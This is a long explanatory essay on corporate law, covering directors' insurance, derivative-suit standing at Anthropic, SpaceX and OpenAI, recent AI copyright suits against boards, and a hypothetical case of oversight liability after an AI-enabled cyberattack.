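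Directors may have to pay out of their own pockets when Side A fails, as some did in a case over self-dealing at Fuqua Industries. A shareholder brought a derivative suit after the directors approved a transaction with a related company. Fuqua was solvent but could not legally reimburse any damages, and the directors' insurer had gone bankrupt, so some of the outside directors had to contribute to the settlement. A disaster large enough to bankrupt several insurers could leave an AI developer's directors in the same position.

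More recent payments also tend to follow personal wrongdoing or gain. A shareholder suit over the Wynn Resorts board's response to sexual misconduct allegations against the company's founder, Steve Wynn, settled in 2019 for $41 million. Wynn paid $20 million, and insurers paid the rest on behalf of the other defendants. In 2023 Tesla's directors agreed to return about $735 million in cash and stock options to settle a suit alleging that they had overpaid themselves. Neither case suggests that an honest but inattentive outside director now faces much greater risk than in 2006.

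A catastrophic AI incident might be more likely than an ordinary corporate failure to meet the conditions under which directors pay out of their own pockets. It could bankrupt a developer whose founders are billionaires and produce claims many times larger than the insurance. The other condition, a securities claim, would be harder to meet. In most of the cases from 2006 where directors paid investors, the investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers false statements in the documents a company uses to sell shares. Investors don't have to prove bad faith under section 11, and outside directors escape liability only if they show they investigated with reasonable care.

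Anthropic's directors now face this kind of exposure, because the company priced its share offering in November 2026, according to a headline on CLS Blue Sky Blog. If its S-1 had concealed a serious safety problem, a section 11 claim would be more dangerous to them than an oversight claim. The company's long list of warnings helps protect them, but a general warning that a danger might arise is a poor defence if the company knew the danger had already arisen.

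### Exclusions for AI

Insurers once covered many AI-related claims because their policies didn't mention AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, a law firm's guide for companies that buy insurance, reports that this is ending and that the most significant recent changes are in directors and officers (D&O) and similar policies. Several insurers now offer "absolute" exclusions for claims connected with any use, development or deployment of AI.

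Berkley, an American insurer, introduced the first of these by July 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Rough Notes, an insurance magazine, reports that AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE have also drafted restrictions on AI claims. An insurer that has drafted a clause doesn't necessarily put it in every policy, and there is no public count of how many D&O policies contain one.

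Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) quotes part of Berkley's wording, which excludes any loss "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. The wording defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. An oversight suit over a dangerous model would plainly arise out of AI, as would most other suits against a frontier developer's board, so a D&O policy with this clause would be nearly worthless to such a company.

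The insurers were probably thinking less about catastrophes than about the suits companies already face. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, attributes the new exclusions to the range of these suits, which include claims that hiring software discriminated against applicants and that companies misled investors about their AI. A retailer might accept a broad exclusion because it expects few AI claims. A frontier developer's brokers would have to get the clause removed or find other insurers, perhaps at a much higher price.

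Jones Day recommends negotiating to remove phrases such as "arising out of" and to add exceptions for traditional risks. These changes could determine whether the insurer pays in an oversight case. If an exclusion applied only to claims *for* errors in a model's output, directors could argue that the suit concerned their own failure to act on warnings. Because courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, directors would have a fair chance of winning that argument, but little chance under Berkley's broader wording.

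The older exclusion for bodily injury raises a similar problem. D&O insurers don't want to pay accident victims, so their policies exclude claims for injury and death. An oversight suit seeks to recover the company's financial loss, and a well-drafted policy covers that loss even if it resulted from deaths. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million in such a suit after crashes that killed 346 people. An AI developer whose policy has a more broadly worded exclusion might not be covered.

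If an exclusion did apply, a solvent company could still pay its directors' lawyers, but only the directors could pay a settlement. Directors would then have much more to fear from a suit, and shareholders would probably recover less. Some people might refuse to join the board, as Allen feared in the Caremark case. Black and colleagues report that fear of liability had long been a leading reason for turning down board seats, even though actual payments by directors were rare.

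Fenwick suggests filling gaps with a captive, an insurer that the company owns. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies use captives to cover directors, including for derivative settlements, but the cover must exclude knowing violations of the law established by a final court ruling. A captive largely brings back the circular payment that the bar on reimbursement was meant to prevent, since the company funds the insurer that pays it.

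In 2020 Tesla disclosed that it had not renewed its D&O insurance because the premiums were too high, and that Elon Musk had agreed to personally provide up to $100 million of cover as another substitute. The arrangement lasted only a few months. Directors who rely on the chief executive to protect their savings may find it harder to stop a product that the chief executive wants to release.

### Insurance for the company's own liability

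D&O insurers don't pay the victims of an accident. A company needs other insurance for that, and insurers are restricting it too.

| Claim after an AI incident | Insurance most likely to apply |
|---|---|
| Injured people sue the developer | General or product liability |
| Business customers sue because the model failed | Technology errors and omissions |
| Hackers steal data from the developer | Cyber |
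| Investors allege that the company misled them | D&O, mainly Sides B and C |
| Shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf | D&O, with Side B for legal fees and Side A for a settlement |

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add it to their general liability policies. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, but those policies were designed for events such as break-ins and data theft, not for everything a model might do. Companies can also buy specialised AI cover, such as that sold by the start-up Armilla in partnership with Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Fenwick says these products are at an early stage and few companies have adopted them.

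Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe is about this kind of liability. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in its S-1 that insurers might lack the expertise as well as the capacity. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

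According to Sellers, Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given some customers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse certain losses without limit. Both facts suggest that a developer's liabilities can exceed its insurance even without a catastrophe.

D&O insurance could be available even if cover for catastrophes is scarce. An insurer that sells $25 million of D&O cover can't lose more than $25 million on that policy, however many people die, so it can price the risk without estimating the full harm. Its greater worry is that one disaster might lead to suits against the boards of many companies at once, including the developer's customers and suppliers.

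If liability insurers pay the developer's victims, the company loses less and its shareholders have less to claim from the directors. If those insurers exclude AI, the company's loss and the shareholders' claim both grow, but the D&O limit stays the same. A board with $300 million of D&O cover has that amount available, before legal fees are deducted, whether the company's uninsured loss is $4 billion or $400 billion.

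## Who could bring the suit?

For years, few people had the right to bring an oversight suit against the directors of companies that do little besides AI, because those companies were private and their shareholders were mostly insiders and business partners. OpenAI is still private, but in 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares can now sue over what its board does after the purchase. SpaceX's shareholders can sue only if together they own more than $50 billion of its stock.

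### Owning shares at the right time

Section 327 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders bring a derivative suit only over conduct that took place while they owned shares, unless they inherited the shares. This prevents a law firm from having a client buy a share after a scandal in order to sue over it. The shareholder must also keep the shares until the case ends, so a merger that eliminates those shares can end the suit.

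At an ordinary Delaware company, a shareholder with a single share can in principle sue. Open Casebook notes that section 327 sets no minimum holding. However, a judge choosing between rival plaintiffs may prefer a pension fund with more at stake.

The plaintiff must be a shareholder, so employees with unexercised options and investors whose loans could later convert into shares don't qualify. This excludes many people at an AI company. Bercea (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, counts 13.2 billion Anthropic shares in existence after the offering and nearly 5 billion more that the company has promised through options and other commitments. Amazon's shareholders can't sue on Anthropic's behalf either, although Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock.

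### Why private shareholders stay quiet

Founders usually sit on the board or run the company, so they would be defendants. Business partners have contracts to protect. According to Bercea, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon and about $121 billion on computing from Google, which also owns Anthropic shares. Neither company would gain much from a suit that could weaken such a large customer.

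Venture funds are more independent, but a suit rarely makes financial sense for them. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a developer worth $500 billion, and a derivative suit recovers $200 million. The money goes to the company, so the fund's shares gain about $2 million. If the publicity lowers the company's value by 1%, the fund loses $50 million. Funds also compete to invest in the next promising start-up, whose founders may avoid an investor that sues boards.

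Employees are the shareholders most likely to know that a board ignored a safety warning. They also depend on the company for their salaries and often for most of their wealth. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Many start-ups also ask employees who receive shares to waive their right to inspect company records, and a shareholder without those records would struggle to plead an oversight claim.

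### Promises not to sue

Investors in private companies sometimes sign away the right to sue as well. The leading Delaware decision is *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), about a struggling software start-up called Fugue. A group led by the investor George Rich offered to rescue the company if its existing investors signed a new agreement that included a promise not to sue over a future sale meeting certain conditions. Two venture funds signed. When Fugue was sold, they sued anyway, alleging that directors and the Rich group had issued themselves cheap shares and options after a buyer showed interest.

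Vice Chancellor Laster held that such a promise can be valid, even though it covers directors' fiduciary duties, if it is specific about what it covers and reasonable in the circumstances. The funds were sophisticated investors who had agreed in writing and could have refused, and the promise concerned one kind of transaction. But Laster let their suit proceed because a contract can't protect people from liability for harm they cause intentionally, and the complaint plausibly alleged bad faith.

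This limit is important for oversight claims because they always require bad faith. An AI developer could ask its investors to promise never to sue over failed oversight, but such a general promise would probably be too vague to enforce, and it couldn't bar a claim that directors had deliberately ignored a danger. It might still discourage investors from suing, since they would have to dispute the contract before they could challenge the board's conduct. Such agreements usually end when a company goes public, and people who buy shares on an exchange haven't signed them.

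### Anthropic's public shareholders

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, above its announced range (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company sold 980 million shares and raised about $81 billion, more than any previous offering. Less than a fifth of the shares went to retail investors, so most went to institutions.

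The new shareholders own about 7% of the company and have very little control over it. In its S-1, Anthropic describes two special shareholdings that confer votes but no right to profits:

- **The founders' share.** A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of a minority of the directors.
- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust.** This body holds the Class T stock, with which it can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

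Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Most of Anthropic's business partners hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no vote. Public investors couldn't replace the board after an AI incident even if all of them wanted to. A derivative suit is therefore one of the few ways they could hold directors to account, other than selling their shares.

The Trust could make such a suit harder to bring. Directors chosen by financially disinterested trustees look able to decide fairly whether the company should sue, at least until a plaintiff can show that those directors probably face liability themselves.

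But the Trust could also provide a plaintiff in two ways, though no one has tested either. If directors had ignored a serious warning, the trustees could remove the ones they had elected and choose replacements. The new majority could then have Anthropic itself sue the old directors. Section 327's rule about when a plaintiff must have owned shares wouldn't apply, because it restricts only shareholders. As a shareholder, the Trust might also be able to bring a derivative suit, though a court could object that it has no financial stake in the company.

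Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, one kind of suit does require a minimum holding. Plaintiffs suing to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests must together own 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*. Before the listing, 2% of Anthropic would have cost roughly $19 billion at its May valuation. Now $2 million is enough, or about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price.

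A shareholder probably doesn't need to meet this minimum to bring an oversight claim, because the claim enforces the ordinary duty of loyalty. Directors might argue that a complaint about risks to humanity is really about balancing, so the minimum applies. A plaintiff could reduce the risk of losing on that point by limiting the complaint to the company's own losses. A large pension fund would meet the minimum anyway.

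### SpaceX's $53 billion threshold

A public listing may do little to help shareholders who want to sue, as SpaceX shows. The company moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that Elon Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering.

Texas lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than 3% of its shares, and SpaceX's bylaws set the threshold at the full 3%. At the offering price, a 3% stake was worth about $53 billion. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but a group would need as many shares as about 70% of those SpaceX sold in the offering. Large index fund managers might eventually hold 3% on their own, but they rarely bring derivative suits.

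Fortune (2026) reported that officials in New York and California objected to the threshold before the offering. The threshold may be hard to overturn. SpaceX told investors that a federal district court had already enforced a similar provision at another Texas company, though others could still challenge it.

A group that reached 3% would have to prove more than it would in Delaware. As SpaceX describes Texas law, a plaintiff has to prove that a director's breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act outside the company's powers. That would cover directors who knowingly approved an illegal release, but it might not cover directors who never asked about safety, unless a court treated their inattention as intentional misconduct.

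SpaceX's bylaws also send derivative suits to the Texas Business Court and provide for arbitration in some circumstances. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) notes that the bylaws ban class actions but still allow derivative suits where they apply. The 3% threshold makes that exception nearly useless. In *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, Ervine (2026) expects the rules on courts, arbitration and class actions to prevent or discourage most shareholder suits in state and federal court.

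A Delaware company can't use its charter or bylaws to keep oversight claims out of the state's courts, because Delaware's statute forbids this for claims that directors breached their duties. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that companies may send investors' federal securities claims to arbitration, but accepts that a separate restriction covers derivative suits based on securities law. Many Delaware companies require shareholders to bring derivative suits in Delaware, where most plaintiffs would bring an oversight claim anyway.

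The greater danger for plaintiffs is that a Delaware company could reincorporate in another state. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed three derivative suits involving Tesla, another of Musk's companies, because its new bylaws required shareholders to sue in Texas. The plaintiffs had filed after Tesla announced its plan to leave Delaware but before the move took effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race to the Courthouse"* (2026). Anthropic would normally need approval from both its board and its shareholders to move. The founders' share could supply most of the votes, but the directors elected by the Trust could refuse to approve the move.

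### OpenAI stays private

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, saying he wanted to do the necessary safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The company still doesn't plan to go public until next year (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Staying private may reduce the pressure for quick profits, but it keeps the number of possible plaintiffs small.

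OpenAI's operating company is a Delaware public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation can appoint and replace the company's directors, so in theory it could install a board willing to sue the old one, much as Anthropic's Trust could. But nearly all the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board after the reorganisation, so they would have been deciding whether to sue themselves.

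An OpenAI employee who owns a single share can bring an ordinary oversight claim. A claim about balancing requires owning 2% of the company, because the alternative threshold of $2 million in shares applies only to listed companies. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, 2% was worth $10 billion. Few shareholders apart from the Foundation, Microsoft and other large investors could own that much.

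| | Anthropic | SpaceX (xAI) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of incorporation | Delaware | Texas | Delaware |
| Publicly traded | Since November 2026 | Since June 2026 | No |
| Who controls the board | Trust elects a majority, and the founders' share decides the rest | Elon Musk | OpenAI Foundation |
| Minimum holding for an oversight suit | None under Delaware's statute | 3% of shares | None under Delaware's statute |

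### Buyers who came too late

The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November can't bring a derivative suit over what its board did before they bought. By then, for example, Anthropic had loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy and its models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the new shareholders couldn't sue over either matter even if directors had handled it in bad faith.

Delaware courts apply this cut-off quite strictly. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), a shareholder alleged that directors of the chipmaker Maxim had backdated executives' stock options over several years. Because he had become a shareholder partway through, in April 2001, the court dismissed his claims about grants made before then and let him pursue his claims about the later ones.

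Failed oversight is harder to date than a grant of options. Suppose Anthropic's directors received a warning in September 2026 that a model's safeguards were easy to defeat, and ignored it. An investor bought shares in November, and in March 2027 somebody used the model to shut down a power grid. The directors would say any breach took place in September. The investor would reply that the directors ignored the warning again at every meeting after November, when they could still have withdrawn the model or repaired the safeguards.

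The investor has the better argument if the danger continued and the board could still act. She could probably use the September warning as evidence of what the directors knew, even though she couldn't sue over their first response to it. But she would have to show that their inaction after November caused the loss. If the model's weights had leaked in October, nothing the board did later could have recovered them, and her claim would probably fail.

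People who owned shares before the listing don't have this problem, but they can no longer bring a derivative suit once they have sold all their shares. According to Bercea, most existing shareholders agreed not to sell some or all of their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders and certain large investors for up to a year. These restrictions preserve their right to sue for a while, but also give them a reason to want the share price to stay high until they can sell.

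Buyers in the offering could still bring a section 11 claim if the S-1 misstated or left out something important about the board's earlier conduct. Section 327 wouldn't apply because they would be suing over their own loss. But they could recover only for the misstatement or omission, not for the failed oversight itself.

### Does a listing solve the problem?

Anthropic no longer lacks potential plaintiffs for conduct after November 2026. Law firms that specialise in shareholder suits normally work for a share of the recovery, so their clients risk little money. Many of these firms monitor pension funds' investments and tell the funds when a company they hold shares in may have a claim. After a serious incident at Anthropic, several firms would probably compete to lead the case. The same has been true of Alphabet and Meta for years.

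A law firm still has to expect a recovery large enough to pay for years of work. Few lawyers would sue over a warning that the board ignored if ignoring it never cost the company anything, however serious the danger was. The listing therefore makes a suit more likely after an expensive failure than after a near miss.

The founders' voting power doesn't stop anyone from suing, as the case against Walmart's directors showed. The S-1's warnings about catastrophic risk don't either, because the claim belongs to the company, so what one shareholder knew when buying shares is mostly irrelevant.

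Private developers may still have no willing plaintiff until they fail and a bankruptcy trustee or creditors take over the claim. State attorneys general have separate powers that don't depend on owning shares. SpaceX lacks plaintiffs because of its bylaws, not because it has too few shareholders. Other developers could move to Texas and copy its rules before an incident.

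## Which incidents would realistically lead to a suit?

The large oversight settlements, including those at Boeing, Walmart and Meta, all followed events that the company survived and could estimate the cost of. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because a disaster that closed the courts could not produce a settlement. But it suggests that the first serious suit against a frontier developer's board will probably follow a sub-catastrophic incident, meaning an AI failure that the company, its shareholders and the courts survive.

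Lawyers' fees help explain the pattern. Walker Newell, who writes for the insurance broker Gallagher, says plaintiffs' lawyers rarely get excited about a scandal that did no direct harm to the business. If a settlement recovered 3% of the company's loss, about the rate in the Meta case, and the lawyers received a quarter of that, they would earn $22.5 million from a $3 billion loss but only $750,000 from a $100 million loss. The smaller fee wouldn't pay for years of work. The real gap is probably narrower, since insurance limits hold down the percentage in the largest cases and a smaller loss might settle for a larger share.

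### The AI suits already filed

Shareholders have nevertheless begun suing over AI before most of the companies involved have lost much. *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026), a post on the copyright litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted five derivative suits over AI training data by 14 August. Two more against Microsoft and one against Alphabet have since brought the total to at least eight.

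| Company | Filed in 2026 | Where | Main allegation against directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe (two suits) | April, June | Federal court in California (April suit) | Exposed the company by letting it train AI on copyrighted work |
| Microsoft (three suits) | From 30 June | Federal court in Washington State | Backed OpenAI while it trained on unlicensed work |
| Nvidia | By early August | Illinois | Failed to remove copyrighted work from training data |
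| Apple | 14 August | Federal court in California | Approved training on pirated books, videos and voice recordings |
| Alphabet | 11 November | Federal court in California | Approved training on pirated datasets and voice recordings |

A union pension fund filed the April suit against Adobe's directors (*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, 2026). The Nvidia plaintiff warns of "potential massive liability" (Hockley, 2026, *Nvidia faces shareholder suit over AI training and ‘fraudulent scheme’*). News reports on the eight suits mention no ruling yet on whether any can proceed.

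The same shareholder, Phil Rosen, brought the Apple and Alphabet cases. In his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) against Apple's directors, he alleges that the company trained language models on Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books, and a video model on clips taken from YouTube without permission. He also accuses Apple of extracting people's voiceprints without the written consent that Illinois law requires. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), he makes similar allegations against 13 Alphabet directors and officers and describes both companies' conduct as "an unlawful business strategy".

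Rosen alleges that the directors knowingly broke the law for profit, as Massey's shareholders alleged about mine safety. This claim avoids the problem that defeated the SolarWinds suit, because copyright law is binding. It is also unrelated to catastrophic risk, so Rosen could win without showing that any model is dangerous.

He would still have to show what the directors knew. He calls the many lawsuits against other AI developers "blazing red flags", but under the Citigroup ruling, trouble at rival companies is weak evidence of wrongdoing at the directors' own company. Directors can also say they believed the training was lawful. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright, but one refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies.

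The alleged losses are another weak point. Rosen lists possible damages, legal fees, lost goodwill and the nearly $45 billion that Apple spent buying back shares at prices he considers inflated. But the authors' and video makers' cases against Apple were still pending when he sued. Newell says suits like these "feel a bit like placeholders" and doubts that defence costs alone could support one. In ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI*, law professor Ann Lipton suggests the early suits may be "feelers", and that more could follow if the financial harm becomes obvious.

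Some of the drafting is careless. Both of Rosen's complaints connect Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with a suit by music publishers, but Anthropic paid it to authors. The Apple complaint gives the number of defendant directors as eleven but names eight, and the file name it cites for Apple's proxy statement contains Adobe's ticker symbol.

Apple is a California corporation, and California law is stricter on directors than Delaware's. It doesn't let a company exempt them from damages for "an unexcused pattern of inattention" that amounts to abandoning their duty, so a win against Apple's board would be weak evidence of how a case under Delaware law would end. But Adobe, Nvidia and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, and courts outside Delaware would normally apply Delaware law to their directors' duties. The first ruling on AI oversight under Delaware law may therefore come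 from a federal court in California.

Rosen can sue in federal court because he also alleges that the directors misled shareholders in proxy statements, the documents a company sends out before a vote. For that claim, he needs to prove only negligence. But in *General Electric v. Cathcart* (1992), a federal appeals court held that shareholders can't recover losses from mismanagement merely because a misleading proxy statement helped the directors win re-election.

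Insurance gives lawyers another reason to sue directors. The D&O Diary (2026), discussing the first Microsoft suit, points out that a D&O policy wouldn't normally cover copyright infringement but may cover a claim that directors allowed it. In the blog's view, insurers will want to exclude such claims but can't easily do so while companies have many other insurers to choose from.

Meta was not among the companies on the August list. In May, five publishers sued Meta, alleging that Mark Zuckerberg "personally authorized and actively encouraged the infringement", according to Fortune (2026). If the publishers established this and won a large judgment, Meta's shareholders would have both a loss to recover and proof of what at least one director knew.

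A September suit against Alphabet's directors over users' privacy looks more like the cases that produced settlements. The Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System filed it after state attorneys general had cost the company more than $2 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026).

### What a large security failure cost UnitedHealth

In February 2024 hackers broke into Change Healthcare, a payment processor that the American health insurer UnitedHealth had bought in 2022. They took data on about 190 million people, and pharmacies and hospitals across the country struggled to get paid. UnitedHealth put its own cost for that year at $3.1 billion. The attack did not depend on AI, but an AI-assisted attack could easily do as much damage.

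UnitedHealth shareholders, including Rhode Island's public pension system, filed an amended complaint in a Minnesota federal court on 7 August 2026. The complaint draws on former insiders' accounts of how the company handled cybersecurity after the acquisition, according to *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026). The shareholders allege that board members ignored risks for years, and that UnitedHealth shut down an internal audit programme that had found problems in its Medicare billing. UnitedHealth declined to comment.

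These shareholders have two advantages over those of SolarWinds. They can cite a binding standard, because federal rules require health companies to protect patients' electronic records, and the insiders may be able to show who received which warnings. But the share price complicates their case, because it reached its record high in November 2024, nine months after the attack, and collapsed later amid problems with medical costs and federal investigations. A security failure costing $3 billion may therefore barely affect the shares of a company with $400 billion in annual revenue, even though the company can document the full loss.

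### Likely triggers at a frontier developer

The largest known bill comes from a copyright case, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for nearly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and the law allows up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. That explains the figure of up to $1 trillion in damages in Soni's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors*. The settlement is a poor guide to what Apple might owe, since the judge excluded Books3 from the authors' class action. But a bill of that size would be nearly ideal for an oversight claim, because it is a definite loss that follows from breaking a known law. Investors who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 can't sue over the settlement because they bought too late.

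Deaths linked to chatbots are likely to cost less per case. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In January 2026 Google and the companion-chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits on undisclosed terms, including the Florida case in which a judge had allowed product liability claims. If a developer paid 100 families $10 million each, it would lose $1 billion. These suits would be better evidence against a board than copyright suits against rivals, because each one concerns alleged harm from the company's own product. Directors who kept hearing of such suits and never asked what managers were changing would find it hard to defend their oversight.

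AI-enabled cyberattacks could do far more damage, but so far the victims have borne most of it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. It banned the accounts and reported no significant loss of its own. A similar attack would lead to an oversight suit only if victims, regulators or departing customers caused the developer losses.

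Breaking a safety statute would cost a company the least. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed with the group's reading. Even if the state's Attorney General sued and won, the penalty for one violation couldn't exceed $1 million. A proven violation would be more useful to shareholders as evidence in a suit about a larger loss.

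### A $3 billion attack

Suppose a listed Delaware developer tests a new model in March, and it breaks into a simulated company network without human help in 14 of 20 attempts. The developer's safety framework says the company must have working filters before it releases a model with that ability. In April, the safety team finds that users can defeat the filters within an hour. The company releases the model in May. In September, criminals use it to shut down software that thousands of shipping firms rely on, at a total cost of $3 billion.

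That $3 billion is other people's loss. Suppose the developer settles with the victims for $900 million and spends another $100 million on lawyers and repairs. It has then lost $1 billion itself, and a pension fund that has owned its shares since January asks for the board's minutes and papers.

The April finding would help the fund more than the March result. The March test showed that the model is good at hacking, a risk the directors could lawfully accept with the right safeguards. But if the filters don't work, as the April finding showed, releasing the model would violate the framework, and therefore SB 53. To plead that the directors ignored a warning, the fund needs records showing that they received the April finding while they could still act on it, that it was specific enough for them to understand the problem, and that they did nothing about it.

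| What the board's records show | Likely result if the directors ask the court to dismiss |
|---|---|
| The May papers contain the April finding, and the minutes of that and later meetings never mention it | The claim probably survives |
| The board never discussed model safety, and no committee was responsible for it | The claim probably survives as a complete failure to set up oversight |
| The safety team told the chief executive, who didn't tell the board | The claim probably fails against outside directors |
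| A slide told directors that "some safeguards need further work" | The claim probably fails because the warning was too vague |
| Directors ordered new filters by July, and managers reported progress | The claim probably fails, even if the new filters didn't work |
| Directors ignored the finding, but most of them left before the fund sued | The new board probably decides whether the company should sue |

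Tian asks who carried out Nvidia's review of a suspect customer, whether they reported to independent directors or to management, and whether any director asked about it. The same questions would suit this case. In the hypothetical, the fund would look for an answer in the papers for the June and August meetings. One recorded question from a director, followed by a dated reply from the safety team, could be enough to protect the directors from liability.

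Other facts could defeat the claim even if the minutes looked terrible. For example, the developer's logs might show that the attackers used the model only to translate emails and did the hacking with other software, in which case the board's failure would not have caused the loss. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss the suit normally accepts the plaintiff's plausible account, so the directors might have to wait until trial to rely on the logs.

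The vague slide is probably the most realistic of these records. A large developer's board will almost certainly have heard something about model safety, which makes a complete failure of oversight hard to plead. Managers also have little reason to tell directors in writing that a planned release would be illegal. If the fund's suit did survive a motion to dismiss, the fund would probably settle for what the insurers could pay, perhaps $100 million to $200 million.

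### Why securities suits may come sooner

Investors who bought the developer's shares before September could sue for securities fraud if the company had misled them about its filters. Suppose the company was worth $500 billion and its shares fell 10% when the public learned of the attack. Shareholders would have lost $50 billion on paper, fifty times the company's own loss. They couldn't recover all of it, because the law compensates only people who bought while the false statement was affecting the price, and only for the part of the fall that resulted from the truth coming out. The potential claim is still far larger than the oversight claim, and investors can recover from the company itself.

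Investors can also sue faster because they are suing over their own losses, so they don't have to ask the board to act first or spend months requesting its records. After the first plaintiff announces a class action, federal law gives other investors only 60 days to apply to lead it, which encourages law firms to move quickly.

Both kinds of suit can arrive quickly, as they did at Nvidia. Its shares fell about 4.3% on 9 November 2026 after new disclosures related to Megaspeed, the suspect customer. Nine days later a shareholder filed a derivative suit that borrowed from a securities class action already before the same California court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). The derivative plaintiff alleges that Nvidia's public filings were misleading and that its share price had fallen 14.8% by 16 November. Microsoft's shareholders also brought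 a securities class action a few weeks before the first derivative suit, over claims about the success of its AI products.

These suits are still hard to win. Investors must plead facts that strongly suggest executives meant to deceive them or were extremely reckless. Judges dismiss claims based on vague, optimistic statements, such as that a company takes safety seriously. Silence usually isn't enough for a claim either. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main antifraud rule covers half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out, but not pure omissions.

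A half-truth can be enough for investors to sue. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a New York federal judge narrowed a suit against the health company CVS, but let investors pursue claims that it had misrepresented the effects of its use of AI. Large frontier developers are especially exposed to such claims because SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. If the developer in the hypothetical wrote in May that its filters "reliably block" requests for help with hacking, the April finding would make that statement look false. Investors would have to prove that the executives responsible for the statement knew of the finding, but not that the directors had seen it.

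So far, investors have mostly sued over commercial promises. In June 2025, Apple shareholders accused the company of downplaying how long it needed to add advanced AI to its Siri assistant. GigaLaw's *Shareholders Sue Apple for Overstating Progress on AI Features* put their losses at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars. A more recent suit against Alphabet concerns the launch date of a Gemini model. Securities suits are less of a threat to a private developer such as OpenAI, because its investors can't use the usual presumption that a public market price reflected the false statement.

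A securities suit depends on whether the company misled its investors, not on how dangerous its product was. If the developer had announced in May that anyone could defeat its filters within an hour, its investors could hardly claim to have been misled, even though the shipping firms would have suffered the same attack. The threat of such suits therefore gives a board much more reason to check the company's safety statements than to delay the model. A securities settlement is also a loss to the company, so shareholders bringing an oversight claim could add it to the damages they seek from the directors.

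### What small incidents teach a board

Suits over small incidents can lead to oversight that also helps with larger ones. When Boeing settled the 737 MAX suit, it agreed to add a director with safety-related experience and to set up an ombudsperson programme for employees to raise concerns. In the Apple case, Rosen asks for stronger internal audits and better oversight of copyright compliance. A developer has to keep records of what its training data contain to find pirated books in them, and the same records could show whether a model was trained on papers about making viruses more dangerous.

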